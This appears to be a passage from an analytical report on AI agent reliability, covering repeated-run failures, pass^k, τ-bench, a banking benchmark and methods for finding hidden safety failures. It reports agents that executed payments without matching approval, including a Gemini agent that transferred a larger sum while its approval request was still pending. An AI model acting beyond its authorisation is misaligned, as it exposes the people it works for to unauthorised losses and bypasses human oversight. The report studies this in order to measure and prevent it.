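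Gemini left out the debt in all eight attempts and Grok in seven. These attempts all paid Ava $16,600, which is $165 too much, and underpaid the other two partners. The payments still added up to $40,000, so checking the total would not have revealed the error. Neither would comparing two Gemini runs. Comparing Gemini with Opus or Sol would have revealed it, since both divided the money correctly every time.

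On another task, all four models tended to make the same mistake. They calculated a customer's refund with the processing fees already deducted, then charged the fees again. This happened in 27 of 32 attempts, so a second model would usually have agreed with the wrong answer.

Most persistent failures were specific to one or a few models. In 51 model-task pairs, the model failed eight times in a row. Another model succeeded at least once on the same task in 47 of these cases, and at least half the time in 23. This is a reason to try a different model on inputs where the first one keeps failing, though the counts somewhat overstate how well the alternatives perform because they use the best of three, picked after the fact.

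### When a failed attempt changes the records

Every attempt in Bank-World starts from a fresh copy of the bank's records, but a retry in a real bank would start from records that the failed attempt had changed, and could pay the same supplier twice. This makes pass@8 too optimistic for this kind of work, unless the agent can make its attempts on a copy and apply only one of them.

The most serious failures involved payments without proper approval. In nine of the tasks with a simulated employee, the agent needed approval for a particular action and amount. In 41 of the 255 attempts where the agent went ahead with such an action, it had no matching approval beforehand. Gemini did this 17 times, Sol 13 times, Opus 11 times and Grok never.

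In one attempt, a Gemini agent had approval to transfer $43,650 and then found evidence that the right amount was $51,800. It asked for a new approval, saw that the request was still pending, and transferred the larger amount anyway. The approval came through about three minutes later. In another attempt at the same task, Gemini waited for approval and received full marks.

The agent had the information it needed in both attempts, so asking it to check more carefully may not be enough. A payment system that rejects any transfer without a matching approval would have blocked all 41 of these actions. The tasks would still not have been completed, but the result would have been delays instead of unauthorised payments.

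On the single-assignment tasks, the agent also left required actions undone in 173 of the 574 attempts where it reached an acceptable main decision. Those failures are easier to repair because a person or a second run can finish the work.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that a single accuracy figure hides most of what matters for a system that acts on its own. They propose twelve measures in four groups:

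- *consistency*, whether repeated runs give the same outcome, take similar steps and cost similar amounts;
- *robustness*, whether the agent still works after a tool error, a change in data format or a rewording of the request;
- *predictability*, whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures;
- *safety*, how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

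Outcome consistency is the measure closest to the subject here. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task. It equals 1 if each task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. This is the same as one minus twice the rate at which two runs of the same task have different outcomes. Model A scores 0.36 and Model B scores 1. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy.

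The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web research and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Further runs used reworded requests, changed data formats and tools that failed 20% of the time. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

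Accuracy rose a lot over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. The models' stated confidence moved closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA it did not get better at distinguishing successes from failures.

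The overall reliability score is a weaker basis for conclusions than the separate measures. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability equally, and consistency covers the order of steps and the cost of each run as well as the outcome. Outcome consistency therefore makes up only a ninth of the total, although users notice it most. Five runs is also a small sample. Because of random variation, an agent with p = 0.5 on every task would score about 0.2 on outcome consistency instead of 0.

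### τ-bench and its successors

τ-bench, which introduced pass^k in 2024, tests whether an agent can help a simulated customer while following company rules and changing records through software tools. *CAST* (2026) counts 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in the original. Barres, a member of the τ-bench team, lists τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026 as its successors. The family now also includes telecom support and banking.

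Leading models now do well on the older subjects. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translated and adapted three of them for Japan. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 90.7% of attempts in airline, 84.5% in retail and 99.4% in telecom.

The banking tasks are much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) presents 97 of them, and the agent has to search 698 documents for the bank's rules and the names of some of the tools it needs. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in its post *τ-knowledge* (2026) that GPT-5.2 had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3% when the tasks came out. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Artificial Analysis tests models separately from Sierra, and the best score on its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* is 51.3%, for Qwen3.8 Max. It gives no pass^k figures.

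GPT-5.5's successes cluster on certain tasks, since its pass^4 would have been only 2% if all tasks had been equally hard for it. After one success, the chance that three more runs all succeed (pass^4 divided by pass^1) rose from 36% for GPT-5.2 to 55% for GPT-5.5. So reliability improved along with accuracy on these tasks, a more encouraging result than Rabanser and colleagues found on GAIA. The two models may have run with different reasoning settings and search tools, which could explain part of the gain.

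The older τ-bench tasks also show how a benchmark can produce persistent failures or hide them. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks had no reliable right answer. In some, the agent had to choose between several payment cards without knowing which the customer wanted. On six airline tasks they repaired, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 27.8% in the English original to 77.8% in the Japanese version. The change of language doesn't explain the gain, because the model did worse in Japanese on the tasks they didn't repair. Several weaker models didn't gain from the repairs.

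The scoring had the opposite fault. If a model returned an empty response, which would have left a customer with nothing, τ-bench tried again up to three times and then dropped the attempt from the average. The small model Qwen3.5-4B ended half of its airline attempts this way and still scored 93.3%. With those attempts counted as failures, it scored 28.7%.

### Finding failures before release

A persistent failure shows up in the first run or two once someone tests the right input, but one run isn't enough to distinguish it from bad luck. Two runs per input are enough to estimate how often outcomes differ between runs, and hence how much retries would help across the whole set. Telling which individual inputs fail persistently takes more runs, since even a task that succeeds 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing all eight runs if it is tried eight times.

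Developers can make such a test much more informative by publishing the number of runs and the shares of inputs that the model never, sometimes and always solved. Rupawalla does this for every model and also lists the number of successes for each task. With these counts, readers can check for near misses, compare models task by task, and look for faulty tests among the tasks that no model solves.

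A pooled failure rate doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in a few prompts, even if it comes from many runs. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran safety-related prompts 100 times each and found failures in about 5.5% of responses at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature one. Broadwater interprets the failures at temperature zero as random behaviour that single runs miss. But the same 5.5% could come from a few prompts that fail nearly every time, and those would need a different remedy.

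Rare failures on inputs that usually work are harder to find. Five good outputs in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, but running every input hundreds of times is expensive. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, developed a way to choose which inputs to test further:

1. Run each prompt five times and have a judge model label every response as safe or unsafe.
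2. Train a classifier to predict unsafe responses from the wording and meaning of the prompts.
3. Score each prompt with a version of the classifier that has not seen its results or those of closely related prompts.
4. Rank the prompts that had no failures in five runs, and test the highest-ranked ones much more often.

To check the ranking, they ran all 5,694 prompts another 150 times on two small open models.

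| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs → 150 runs | 7.50% → 7.54% | 0.63% → 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe response, 5 runs → 150 runs | 771 → 1,554 | 84 → 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in the first 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the 150 later runs | 790 | 214 |
| Share of those failing prompts found in the top-ranked 10% | 25.4% | 18.7% |

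Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the overall failure rate but missed about half of the prompts that could fail on Qwen and more than two thirds on Gemma. The ranking found about twice as many failing prompts as a random choice, which would have found 10% of them, but it still missed most of them. For Qwen, choosing the prompts most similar to ones that had already failed worked almost as well as the classifier.

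Some of the hidden failures may be errors by the judge. In a check of 200 responses, a human rater disagreed with about one in five of the judge's "unsafe" labels. The experiment also covered only safety prompts, where failures may cluster by topic more than they do in banking or customer service.

The classifier scores a prompt without using that prompt's own results, so the same method could in principle pick out untested inputs. That would help more with persistent failures, where the main difficulty is finding the right input to run. The experiment didn't test this.

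### Matching the response to the cause

The simplest response to a stochastic failure is to try again, provided that someone can recognise the failure and the first attempt did no damage. On Bank-World's 25 single-assignment tasks, 16% to 27% of such retries would succeed, depending on the model. The gain may be modest if the model itself must choose among its attempts. A small model that did this on command-line tasks achieved less than a third of the possible improvement. Where users can receive only one output, training on selected samples can give that output part of the benefit of multiple attempts, as it did for speech.

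It may also be possible to stop a bad run before it finishes. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) predicted success or failure from an agent's actions and its tools' responses. With about 33 labelled runs of the same task, their best predictor ranked a random success above a random failure between 78% and 95% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. They left out tasks where ten trial runs had all succeeded or all failed, so the method is for stochastic failures. Ordinary requests rarely come with 33 labelled runs, so the method is more practical for jobs that an agent repeats often.

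When a failure persists, the first thing to check is the test, because many tests in τ-bench and FrontierMath turned out to be faulty. If the test is sound, something about the system has to change.

**Better inputs.** In a small Bank-World pilot, Rupawalla added a list of required outcomes to the instructions for two tasks, without giving amounts or steps. On one task, the agents completed the required work items in all four runs with the list and in none of the four without it. Four runs are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the result suggests that the agents could do the work and didn't realise it was part of the job. Shi and colleagues gave agents the right documents at the start. The best success rate was 39.7% with the documents provided and 25.5% when agents had to search for them, although different models achieved the two results. Most failures remained, so search was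 only part of the problem.

Web access probably helped ChatGPT Agent solve some of the FrontierMath problems that only it solved, but that comparison didn't isolate the effect of web access. The evidence for switching models is more direct, since another model often succeeded on banking tasks that one model had failed eight times.

Training works best when it supplies what the model lacks. For example, a Japanese speech model learned to pronounce words it had kept misreading from a teacher that had the correct readings.

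**Abstention.** A system can decline to answer when it expects to fail, but its own confidence can predict failure poorly, as the small models' forecasts on command-line tasks showed. Requiring a higher score from a reward model worked better for film reviews, though it also rejected some good ones.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that act without review, but they didn't test how well human review works. The Bank-World counts give an idea of how much it could help. If a person handled the eight single-assignment tasks that Opus never solved, Opus's success rate would be 62% on the remaining 17, compared with 42% on all 25. Sending a person eight tasks at random would leave the rate at about 42%. The benefit would probably be a little smaller on fresh attempts, because the same runs were used to choose the tasks and measure the gain.

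A cautious bank might let Opus work alone only on the six tasks it solved every time. Even on those tasks, eight successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. To show that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of attempts at a task, the bank would need about 300 runs of that task without a failure.
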